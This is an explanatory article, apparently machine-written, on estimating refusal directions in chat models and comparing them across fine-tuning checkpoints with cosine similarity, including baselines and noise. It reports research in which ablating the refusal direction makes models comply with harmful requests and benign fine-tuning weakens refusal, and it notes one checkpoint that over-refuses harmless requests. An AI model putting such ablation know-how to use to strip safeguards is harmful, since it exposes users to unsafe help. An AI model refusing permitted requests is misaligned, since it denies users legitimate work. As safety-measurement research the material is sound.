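# Cosine similarity between refusal directions before and after fine-tuning

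## How a refusal direction is estimated and compared across checkpoints

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users and decline harmful requests. Harmful and harmless requests produce different activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The *refusal direction* is an estimate of how these activations differ on average between the two kinds of request, usually measured just before the model begins its answer. To see how fine-tuning, or further training on new data, affected refusal, researchers estimate this direction in the chat model before fine-tuning, called the *aligned model*, and again in the fine-tuned model. Both are *checkpoints*, or saved states of the model's weights. The researchers then report the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite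 ways.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contains nothing harmful, which is why people want a score that compares refusal directions before and after it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on only 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) track much the same quantity as *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives the requested help. They point out that this kind of rate can't distinguish between a model that has stopped separating harmful from harmless requests internally and one that still separates them but refuses less.

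Comparing directions is one way to examine changes beyond the refusal rate. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which tests a defence for models that write code, reports the comparison as an angle. Harmful fine-tuning turned directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4° without the defence and 20.4° with it, which correspond to cosines of about 0.58 and 0.94. The paper treats the smaller angle as evidence that the defence preserved safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how the two vectors were estimated.

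### Where the numbers come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the length of the list as 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. The list begins as the token's embedding, a stored vector for that piece of text, and each layer then adds to it twice. The attention part adds information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. The MLP part, a small network inside the layer, adds the result of a computation on this one token alone. For the token at position i:

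x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The residual stream after any layer is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The activation at layer 15 and a given token, for example, is the vector copied from the stream at that token after layer 15.

Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model's weights, so it makes sense to compare the 300th number in one checkpoint's refusal direction with the 300th number in the other's. These positions may not correspond in two models that were trained separately. Tsatsos describes earlier work on models with planted backdoors, in which a direction for detecting the backdoor transferred between models that shared a base model but not to a different base.

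Software also wraps each user request in a *chat template* before the chat model receives it. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, then one marker after it to close that turn and another to start the assistant's. The tokens after the request are the same every time. In Llama-3.1, the last of them is a line break.

The *request's last token* is the final token of what the user wrote. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the first position where the model has access to the whole request. The *template's last token* is the final token of the formatting that follows the request, and the model computes the first token of its answer from it. This token is always the same, so any difference between two activations there must come from earlier tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*,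 found that activations at the request's last token group by what the request asks for, while those at the template's last token group by whether the model refuses.

### From prompts to a direction

Most later work copies its procedure from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful requests from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions of the kind "Describe two benefits of going to college". They ran the chat model on each and stored the activation x(p) that prompt p produced at a given layer and token. Then they averaged within each group and subtracted:

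μ = (1/n) Σ x(p), summed over the n harmful prompts

ν = (1/m) Σ x(p), summed over the m harmless prompts

r = μ − ν

This is the *difference of means*, and r is the *contrast vector*. Its direction shows which way the two means differ. Its length ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, shows how far apart they are. Dividing by the length leaves a vector of length one:

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

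The refusal direction r̂ is the unit vector along r, the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, so it points from the harmless mean toward the harmful one. The *class gap* is the distance between the two means along a given direction, and along r̂ it equals ‖r‖.

Each combination of layer and token gives its own r, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose one per model using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They wanted a vector that strongly affected refusal in the two experiments described below but changed answers to harmless prompts very little. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may only promote particular words, such as the "I" that opens "I cannot". The chosen token was the template's last in 9 of their 13 models and the fifth from the end in the two Llama-3 models. The chosen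 layer varied more, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

Zhao and colleagues used the same arithmetic at the request's last token to define the *harmfulness direction*, the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at that position. They gave it a separate name because of an experiment in which they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's reply to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not.

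### How the direction earned its name

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, so the difference between their averages could partly reflect length or style. That difference alone therefore does not show that the resulting vector is related to refusal. Cao and colleagues address this concern with pairs of prompts matched for word count. Arditi and colleagues linked the vector to refusal through two interventions on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

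In the first, *ablation*, they removed the component along r̂ from the activations while the model was running. They gave each model 100 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of them without ablation and rarely refused with it. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A model can avoid saying "I cannot" and still give no harmful help, so they also had a second model classify each answer as safe or unsafe. The safe share fell from 97% to 15%.

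In the second experiment, *addition*, they added the contrast vector r, at its original length, to the activations at the layer it came from while each model answered 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three ways yoga benefits physical health, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

Removing the component along this direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal, so the direction has a causal effect in these models, though later research has found more than one direction with such effects. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description, say that the vector might represent something like "harm" or "danger", and describe their extraction method as a set of heuristics that is probably not the best available.

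The interventions tested one vector in one model. A researcher who repeats the averaging on a fine-tuned checkpoint gets a new vector, which is also called the refusal direction because the procedure is the same. Unless the researcher also repeats the interventions, they haven't shown that the new vector controls refusal in the new checkpoint.

### Taking the cosine

The comparison itself is short. Run the same prompts through the fine-tuned checkpoint, read the same layer and the same token, and compute a second contrast vector r′. Then

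cos θ = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖) = r̂ · r̂′

where the dot product r · r′ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, used this method to follow three models through ten epochs (passes over the training data) of fine-tuning on reasoning problems and general dialogue. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the direction at the final token of the prompt and compared it with the starting direction. They kept every layer instead of selecting one per model as Arditi and colleagues did, so their result is a curve over layers for each epoch. Any single number quoted from such a study depends on the chosen layer. Du, Fan and colleagues also treat an absolute value near 1 as a sign of little drift. This causes no problem here because all the cosines they plot are positive, but in general the sign should be kept. A cosine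 of −1 would be about as large a change as possible, because it would mean that the harmful and harmless means had traded places along the old direction.

A toy model with three numbers per token, two harmful prompts and two harmless ones shows the whole computation.

| | Aligned model | Fine-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, harmful prompts | (5, 4, 1) and (3, 6, 1) | (4, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3) |
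| Activations, harmless prompts | (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2) |
| Harmful mean | (4, 5, 1) | (3, 3, 3) |
| Harmless mean | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Contrast vector | (3, 4, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Length of contrast vector | 5 | 3 |
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) |

The dot product of the contrast vectors is 3×2 + 4×1 + 0×2 = 10. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 5×3, gives a cosine of 0.67, or an angle of about 48°. If the second contrast vector were a tenth as long, (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), the cosine would still be 0.67, because scaling the vectors to length one discards the size of the gap between the classes.

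### Re-estimated and frozen directions

The vector r̂′ in this example is a *re-estimated direction*, computed from the fine-tuned checkpoint's own activations. It gives the direction in which the two means differ after fine-tuning. A *frozen direction* is the aligned model's r̂ applied unchanged to the fine-tuned checkpoint's activations, which tests how well the old direction still separates the prompts.

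In the toy model the frozen direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Taking its dot product with the aligned model's means gives 6.4 for harmful and 1.4 for harmless, a class gap of 5. With the fine-tuned means it gives 4.2 and 2.2, a gap of 2. So 40% of the original gap is left along the old direction. The cosine was 0.67, and the two figures differ because the frozen gap depends on length as well as angle:

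gap along the frozen direction = r̂ · r′ = ‖r′‖ cos θ

The frozen gap here is 3 × 0.67 = 2. If the new contrast vector had been 7.5 long instead of 3, still at 48° to the old one, the frozen gap would have been 5, the same as before fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues measure *retention*, the ratio of separation after fine-tuning to separation before it, using a frozen readout from the aligned model. They define separation as the difference between the mean scores of the two classes divided by the spread of scores within them. Retention can therefore fall because the gap between the means narrows or because the scores become more scattered, so it need not equal the ratio of the gaps alone. They froze the readout to test whether the aligned model's own readout still separates the classes after fine-tuning. A readout refitted to each checkpoint would show only that the information is present somewhere.

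Re-estimating a direction on each model and reusing the old one can give very different impressions of the same pair of models. Tsatsos compared four base models (which have not had chat training) with two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model trained on text written by a stronger model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. The re-estimated direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between base and successor, giving cosines of about 0.96 to 0.82. Tsatsos also trained a linear probe on each base model to score activations as safe or unsafe, and applied it unchanged to the successors. Its AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The related-work discussion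 in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concludes that an auditor who knows how far the safety direction has turned between models still knows little about whether an old probe will keep working.

Those two findings differ partly because they use different measures. AUC depends only on how prompts rank, so the classes can move much closer together before it drops. Tsatsos therefore also checked class separation. For the reasoning models, the old probe kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the successor's separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 expected if rotation alone caused the loss. The study used plain text without a chat template, averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt and did not measure refusal. It is good evidence that re-estimating a direction and reusing a frozen one can give different results, but it provides little evidence about how a rotation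 of that size would affect a chat model's refusals.

### The prompts carry labels for content

Both approaches sort prompts by what they ask for, not by how the model answers. Arditi and colleagues did filter their validation and test prompts by the model's tendency to refuse, dropping harmful prompts it seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. They describe no such filter for the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts used to compute the means. The calculation therefore doesn't require the model to refuse anything. Even a checkpoint that answers every harmful request has a mean activation for each set of prompts, and the difference between the two means has a direction unless they are equal.

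Some researchers sort prompts by the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues built their reference clusters from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. This ties the clusters more closely to what the model does, but the method fails on a checkpoint that has stopped refusing, since the first group would be empty. Labelling prompts by content avoids that problem, but it produces a "refusal direction" even if the checkpoint never refuses.

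*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares vectors estimated from the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the same prompts and formula. The procedure produced a vector for the base model as readily as for the chat model, even though the base model gave refusal phrases on only 21% of harmful prompts. The two vectors had a very low cosine similarity, and only the chat model's vector had much effect on refusal in the chat model. Ablating it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's vector left them at 95%. Adding the chat model's vector made the chat model refuse every harmless prompt, while adding the base model's vector made it refuse 8%. The procedure selects the most effective layer and token, so if these differed between the two models, that could account for part of the low cosine.

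Arditi and colleagues had earlier taken the refusal direction from each of four chat models and compared it, unchanged, with activations in the corresponding base model. Activations on harmful prompts had high cosine similarity with the direction, and activations on harmless prompts did not. They inferred that the representation already exists before chat training and that the training puts it to use for refusal. These cosines compare a direction with single activations, so their size can't be used to infer the cosine between two directions. The conclusion seems to contradict that of Du, Li and colleagues, but most of the conflict is explained by the fact that Du, Li and colleagues re-estimated the direction instead of keeping it fixed. A base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts can differ along the chat model's direction even if the difference between their means points mostly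 in another direction.

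## What counts as a high or low cosine in thousands of dimensions

The cosine changes slowly at small angles, so a score close to 1 can correspond to a sizeable turn. A turn of 11° lowers it by only 0.02. Splitting the re-estimated direction into two parts makes the change easier to see:

r̂′ = cos θ · r̂ + sin θ · u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to the old direction r̂. The cosine is the length of the new direction's part along r̂, and sin θ = √(1 − cos² θ) is the length of its part along u. At a cosine of 0.98, the part along u has length √(1 − 0.9604), or about 0.2.

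| Cosine | Angle | Length outside the old direction | Share of squared length outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.71 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 66° | 0.92 | 84% |

The part of the new refusal direction perpendicular to the old one, r̂, matters when someone applies r̂ to the new checkpoint. For example, if the difference between the new harmful and harmless means has length 10 and a cosine of 0.98 with r̂, removing the component along r̂ from the activations still leaves the means about 2 apart. The cosine doesn't show whether that gap affects refusal, and a cosine of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of refusal is left.

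### The random baseline

One way to judge a cosine is to compare it with the cosines we'd expect between unrelated directions. To model these, we can keep r̂ fixed and draw a unit vector v at random, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the axes doesn't change the angle between the vectors, so we can place r̂ along the first axis, as (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then v₁, the first entry of v.

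With r̂ as a coordinate axis, the cosine between r̂ and a random unit vector is the vector's entry on that axis. This entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. In three dimensions it would be 0.58, so everyday intuition about angles is a poor guide here. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random directions lie within 2° of a right angle to r̂.

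*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares three directions in each of two chat models with random vectors, and all six cosines are below 0.05 in absolute value. The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations favour some directions over others. Directions from two unrelated contrasts can therefore have a cosine further from 0 than the formula predicts.

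For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 is about 26 standard deviations above zero. This is less impressive than it sounds, because fine-tuning is unlikely to replace the refusal direction with a random one. A fine-tuned checkpoint starts as a copy of the aligned model, and most of its weights usually change little. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that raw activations kept a cosine above 0.96 with their original values throughout training on four different tasks. Much of that similarity comes from features common to all prompts, which cancel when the refusal direction is computed by subtracting one mean activation from another. The 0.96 figure therefore doesn't predict the cosine between refusal directions, but it does show that the two checkpoints are far from unrelated.

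Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 20 public checkpoints with the aligned models of their families. The lowest cosine they found was 0.18, in a model with 2,048 dimensions. That is eight standard deviations above the mean of zero for random directions, yet the checkpoint's safety score was 14 points below the aligned model's. A cosine above the random baseline shows little more than that the two checkpoints are related, which the researcher already knows.

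### Better reference points

A researcher can find a practical ceiling for the cosine by estimating the aligned model's refusal direction twice, using different prompts of the same kind, and taking the cosine between the two estimates. This ceiling is below 1 because each mean comes from a limited number of prompts.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeatedly drew 32 harmful prompts that Gemma-2-9B refused and 32 benign ones that it answered. When the prompts came from the same source, the average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the source. When they compared directions from their large training pool with one from XSTest, the average was 0.70. A researcher who used one collection before fine-tuning and another afterwards could therefore report a rotation of about 46° in a model that had not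 changed.

The ceiling that sampling error puts on the cosine also depends on the model and the layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) resampled its prompts and re-estimated the refusal direction in versions of three models. The cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. A cosine of 0.75 between the directions before and after fine-tuning would therefore indicate a clear change in most of these models, but could be sampling error in those Qwen layers.

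Measuring a direction for an unrelated concept in the same two checkpoints shows how much fine-tuning changed the model's representations in general. Du, Li and colleagues estimated both a refusal direction and a truthfulness direction in base, intermediate and final versions of Llama-3.1-8B, covering the training from base to chat model. The truthfulness direction, the difference between mean activations on true and false statements, stayed very similar across versions, while the base model's refusal direction had very low cosines with the later ones. This suggests that the training affected refusal more than truthfulness. The comparison is imperfect because they chose the layer differently for the two concepts. Ideally, both directions would come from the same layer and token.

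Cao and colleagues made a closely matched comparison using retention instead of cosine. They trained a second probe on each aligned model to detect whether a request was longer than its class median, then froze it. Both probes read the template's last token, and the table gives their median retention.

| Property read by the frozen probe | Fine-tunes that kept refusal | Fine-tunes that weakened refusal |
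|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Long or short | 0.72 | 0.58 |

In the models with the 0.87 figure, the length probe lost more than the harmfulness probe, so some loss at this token seems to be a normal effect of fine-tuning. The figure is therefore not enough by itself to show even mild damage to the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In the models where fine-tuning weakened refusal, however, the harmfulness probe lost much more than the length probe.

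The same study shows the value of another reference, a fine-tune that left refusal intact, to indicate how much change is compatible with continued refusal. The closest match to the fine-tune being studied starts from the same aligned model and uses the same training recipe on different data. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 everyday instructions from Alpaca, which weakened its refusals, and on the same number of maths problems, which did not. Several reference models are better than one because results vary by chance between training runs. Three runs with the same model and data could differ in harmful compliance by as much as 26 percentage points.

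Checkpoints that keep refusing do not all keep the same direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows OLMo, an open model, through its released training stages. From the first round of supervised fine-tuning onward, the checkpoints refused nearly all the harmful test prompts, and their refusal vectors stayed closely aligned with the final model's. The data from Han and Takahashi are more mixed:

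- Vikhr, a general instruction-following model, had a cosine of 0.98 and a safety score 6 points above its aligned model's.
- CyberXP, trained to assess cyber threats, had a cosine of 0.86 and a safety score 2 points lower.
- A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to call software functions had a cosine of only 0.71, yet its safety score was 18 points higher. It also refused many more harmless requests.

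The scores come from three automated judges that often disagreed, so a 2-point difference means little. The third case is still a reason not to treat a 45° turn as evidence that a model has become less safe.

All of these reference values need to be computed at the same layer and token as the cosine being studied. Han and Takahashi found that changing the layer, or averaging over a different number of final tokens, could shift the cosine by about 0.5 for several checkpoints, which is more than many of the changes a researcher might hope to detect.

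### One score against each reference

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an aligned model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, estimates the new refusal direction on fresh prompts, and finds that its cosine with the old one is 0.85. The direction has turned by 32°, and the component of the new unit vector perpendicular to the old direction has length 0.53. All the values in this table are invented except the random baseline.

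| Reference | Value | Reading of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0, with standard deviation 0.016 | The checkpoints are related |
| Aligned model on new prompts | 0.98 | The turn is larger than new prompts would explain |
| Aligned model on new prompts | 0.86 | There is no clear sign of a turn |
| Unrelated concept | 0.97 | Refusal turned much more than this concept |
| Unrelated concept | 0.83 | Refusal turned about as much as this concept |
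| Fine-tunes that kept refusal | 0.95 to 0.98 | The turn is unusually large for a model that still refuses |
| Fine-tunes that kept refusal | 0.80 to 0.97 | Models that still refuse can turn this far |

Suppose the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 0.85. If the aligned model scores 0.98 against itself, an unrelated concept scores 0.83, and fine-tunes with intact refusal range from 0.80 to 0.97, then the direction has probably moved, but the score gives no particular reason to suspect a loss of refusal. If the unrelated concept instead scores 0.97 and the intact fine-tunes range from 0.95 to 0.98, then 0.85 is unusual and the change is specific to refusal. That would be a good reason to test the model's answers and repeat the ablation and addition experiments, but it still wouldn't show that the change in direction had weakened refusal.

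### Why the two models must share coordinates

The cosine is meaningful only if each coordinate of the residual stream has the same role in both models, and the architecture does not determine that role.

Shuffling the order of the numbers in a model's residual stream, and reordering every weight that reads from or writes to it in the same way, would leave the model's answers exactly the same. But it could turn a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the earlier toy model, into (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With thousands of positions, a random shuffle would usually bring the cosine close to 0.

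Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the new checkpoint starts from the old one's weights, so each position starts with the same role. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless prompts in its base model, which fits this explanation. Du, Li and colleagues found that truthfulness directions still matched after training, while refusal directions had a low cosine. Scrambled coordinates can't explain that low cosine, because scrambling would have stopped the truthfulness directions from matching too.

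Models trained separately start from different random weights, so their activation coordinates don't correspond. Han and Takahashi compared refusal directions from small Llama and Qwen models at the same relative depth and found a cosine of about −0.05. The cosine can be computed because both models use 2,048 numbers per token, but it gives almost no evidence about whether they refuse in similar ways. Two models with the same mechanism in different coordinates could easily give the same score. To compare them, a researcher would first need to learn a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. Earlier work has used such mappings to transfer interventions between model families.

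### Why the sign matters

The refusal direction points from harmless to harmful, so its sign has a definite meaning. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on written safety reasoning, and the success rate of adversarial harmful prompts fell from 36.0% to 17.2%. They subtracted the direction in another version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the share of benign test prompts that the model refused fell from 31.6% to 20.4%.

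A negative cosine can point to an opposing effect. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen between the refusal direction and a vector for a persona the model can adopt. The paper interprets the negative values as a component of the persona that opposes refusal. The absolute values would show only that the two directions are related.

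If a researcher judges drift between checkpoints by the absolute value of the cosine, as Du, Fan and colleagues propose, the comparison loses the sign. Suppose the new contrast vector has length 5. At a cosine of 0.6, the harmful mean lies 3 above the harmless mean along the old direction, and at −0.6 it lies 3 below, but the absolute value is 0.6 in both cases. When the cosine is −0.6, a detector based on the old direction would tend to rank harmless requests as more harmful than harmful ones.

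Taking absolute values can also hide sign errors. If a researcher accidentally subtracts the harmful mean from the harmless one in only one checkpoint, two directions that should be identical will have a cosine of −1. The researcher could notice the mistake from the negative sign, but not from an absolute value of 1, which looks like perfect stability.

Some other methods, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, leave the sign arbitrary. In that case, the researcher can orient each direction so that harmful prompts score higher on average than harmless ones in the checkpoint it came from, before computing the signed cosine.

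## How estimation noise lowers or raises the score

A contrast vector varies slightly with the sample of prompts used to compute it. *Estimation noise* is the difference between that vector and the one a researcher would get by averaging over every prompt of the same kind. It can lower or raise the cosine between two checkpoints, depending largely on whether the researcher ran the same prompts through both.

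### How large the error is

Write the estimated contrast vector as the true one plus an error:

r̃ = r + ε

Over many possible samples, the error averages to zero in every entry, because a sample is as likely to miss in one direction as in the other. Its length does not average to zero. If one entry of the activation has variance s² across harmful prompts, the mean of that entry over n prompts has variance s²/n. The same holds for the harmless prompts, and the variances of two independent means add up when one is subtracted from the other. Summing over all entries gives

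expected ‖ε‖² = S / n

where n is the number of prompts per class and S is the *summed variance*: the variance of each entry within each class, added up over all entries and both classes. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a similar result for directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. With the concept examples fixed, the variance of the difference of means falls in proportion to one over the number of random examples.

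An error of a given size matters more when the contrast is short, so the useful quantity is the squared error relative to the squared length of the true contrast:

e = S / (n‖r‖²)

The squared length of an estimated contrast vector averages ‖r‖²(1 + e), so the estimate tends to be too long as well as slightly off in direction.

### Separate prompts lower the score

Suppose a researcher estimates the aligned model's contrast vector (A) on one set of prompts and the fine-tuned checkpoint's (B) on a separate set. The dot product of the two estimates has four parts:

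r̃_A · r̃_B = r_A · r_B + r_A · ε_B + ε_A · r_B + ε_A · ε_B

The last three average to zero, because the two errors are independent and each averages to zero. So noise leaves the dot product unchanged on average, but it lengthens both vectors, and the cosine divides by their lengths. The result is

score ≈ cos θ / √((1 + e_A)(1 + e_B))

where θ is the angle between the true contrast vectors. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. It works well when the error is spread over many directions, since the lengths and the dot product then stay close to their averages.

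The formula has been accurate in tests on a single model, where the true cosine is 1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + e). Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared it with simulations in eleven settings, and the largest error was 0.0015. The formula's predictions were also within 0.0008 of the values measured on real activations at each of six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model.

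If the true contrast has squared length 1 and the same direction in both checkpoints, the true cosine is 1. With a summed variance of 20 and 32 prompts per class, e is 20/32, or 0.625, and the expected score is 1/1.625, about 0.62. The expected score rises to 0.86 with 128 prompts per class and 0.96 with 512. Someone who treated 0.62 as the true cosine would report that the direction had rotated by 52°.

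Repeating the measurement may not reveal that noise has lowered the score. An estimation error spread over thousands of entries has nearly the same length in every sample, so each new pair of samples gives a similarly low score. Using a compressed version of the Qwen model, Varshney split 89 prompts per class into random halves 200 times. The directions from the two halves had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the average was almost four standard deviations below 1.

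A summed variance of 20 times the squared contrast length is high for a refusal direction. Varshney's measurements, which used harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, imply a ratio of 2.6 to 2.8 at layers 4, 8 and 12 of the Qwen model and 0.8 to 1.0 at layers 16, 20 and 24. The next table gives the expected score for two identical directions at ratios of 0.8, 2.8 and 20.

| Prompts per class | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 2.8 | Ratio 20 |
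|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With 128 prompts per class, noise would lower the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 in this model, which is too little to explain a cosine of 0.8 between separate prompt sets. These figures come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one pair of prompt collections, so they may not hold for other models or prompts.

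Attenuation multiplies the true cosine, so it lowers the score most for directions that are nearly parallel. Telezhkina and Wied (2026), in *Cosine metric as a structural economic similarity measure*, simulated this for vectors of three regression coefficients, 10,000 times per setting. With 50 observations, the average estimate was 0.947 for a true cosine of 0.99, 0.861 for 0.9, 0.479 for 0.5 and about 0 for 0. Each of the nonzero averages is about 96% of the true value, as expected if attenuation multiplies every cosine by the same factor. With 1,000 observations, the average for a true cosine of 0.99 was 0.988. The pattern carries over to refusal directions, but the sample sizes don't, because these vectors have far fewer dimensions than activations and come from a different kind of estimate.

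### A shorter contrast can look like a rotation

Fine-tuning can move the harmful and harmless means closer together without changing the direction between them (a later section describes real cases), so the true cosine is still 1. But e depends on the squared length of the contrast, so halving that length quadruples e if the scatter of the prompts stays the same.

In the example with a summed variance of 20 and 128 prompts per class, e is 0.156 in the aligned model. If the fine-tuned checkpoint's contrast is half as long, its e is 0.625, and

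score ≈ 1 / √(1.156 × 1.625) ≈ 0.73

compared with 0.86 before the contrast shrank. The score has dropped by 0.13 with no rotation at all. A quieter model gives some protection, but only up to a point:

| Length of the fine-tuned contrast | Summed variance 20 | Summed variance 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| One half | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| One quarter | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| One tenth | 0.23 | 0.55 |

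All of these scores are for parallel contrasts and separate sets of 128 prompts per class. They matter because researchers want to study checkpoints that have lost some of their separation between harmful and harmless requests. If the refusal direction in such a checkpoint has a cosine of 0.55 with the aligned model's, it may have turned by 57°, or the contrast may have become too short to estimate its direction accurately from 128 prompts per class.

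The lengths of the contrast vectors help to tell these apart. A researcher can estimate S in each checkpoint from the spread of the activations and subtract S/n from the squared length of the estimated contrast. If this removes most of the squared length, the direction is mostly noise. Varshney made this correction for the Qwen model, and the separation at layer 16, in units of the standard deviation per entry, fell only from 61.43 to 61.33.

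The same quantities determine how many prompts a study needs. For two estimates of the same direction to have a cosine similarity of 0.98, n, the number of prompts per class, must be 49 times the ratio of summed variance to squared contrast length. A ratio of 2.8 requires about 137 prompts per class, and a ratio of 20 requires 980. If fine-tuning halves the contrast length, the checkpoint needs four times as many prompts as the aligned model to reach the same precision.

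### Shared prompts can raise the score

Most studies run the same prompts through both checkpoints, as Nguyen and colleagues did with every version of their three models, so the errors in the two contrast vectors are not independent. Suppose the sample of harmful requests contains unusually many questions about hacking. The aligned model's mean activation on harmful requests shifts toward its representation of hacking. The fine-tuned checkpoint started from the same weights and probably represents hacking in much the same way, so its mean shifts in a similar direction. The two contrast vectors are then similar partly because they share the same sampling error.

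In the dot product above, the term ε_A · ε_B no longer averages to zero. Let c be the correlation between the errors: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point the same way in every sample, with lengths in a fixed proportion. The expected score becomes

score ≈ (cos θ + c √(e_A e_B)) / √((1 + e_A)(1 + e_B))

If both checkpoints have the same e, this simplifies to a weighted average:

score ≈ (1 / (1 + e)) cos θ + (e / (1 + e)) c

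So noise moves the score from the true cosine toward c, which is 0 when the two checkpoints use separate prompts and 1 when their errors are fully shared. The table uses a squared contrast length of 1 and a summed variance of 20 for both checkpoints.

| True cosine | Prompts per class | Separate prompts | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 128 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
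| 0.5 | 128 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.86 | 1 |

Two orthogonal contrasts can therefore score 0.14 with 128 prompts per class, and 0.38 with 32. In 4,096 dimensions, even 0.14 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean for random directions, and a reader could easily mistake it for a remnant of the old refusal direction.

Shared errors raise the score much less when the true cosine is high. With 128 prompts and fully shared errors, a true cosine of 0.90 gives a score of 0.91. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning is therefore reasonable when a researcher suspects that the direction has barely moved, since it removes most of the downward bias and adds little upward bias. It is a poor way to check whether any similarity is left after finding a cosine of 0.3.

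It also doesn't fully solve the problem of a shrunken contrast. In the example with a summed variance of 20, fully shared errors raise the score from 0.73 to 0.96 when the contrast shrinks to half its length, but from 0.23 to only 0.58 when it shrinks to a tenth. This is because the same error rotates a short vector much further than a long one.

How much of the error the two estimates share depends on how fine-tuning changed the activations on individual prompts. Varshney works through the equivalent question for *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The altered model's activation on a prompt is the original activation plus a change. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean cancels any part of the change that is the same for every prompt. The part that varies from prompt to prompt adds an error that the original model did not have, so the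 errors are correlated but not identical, and c is below 1.

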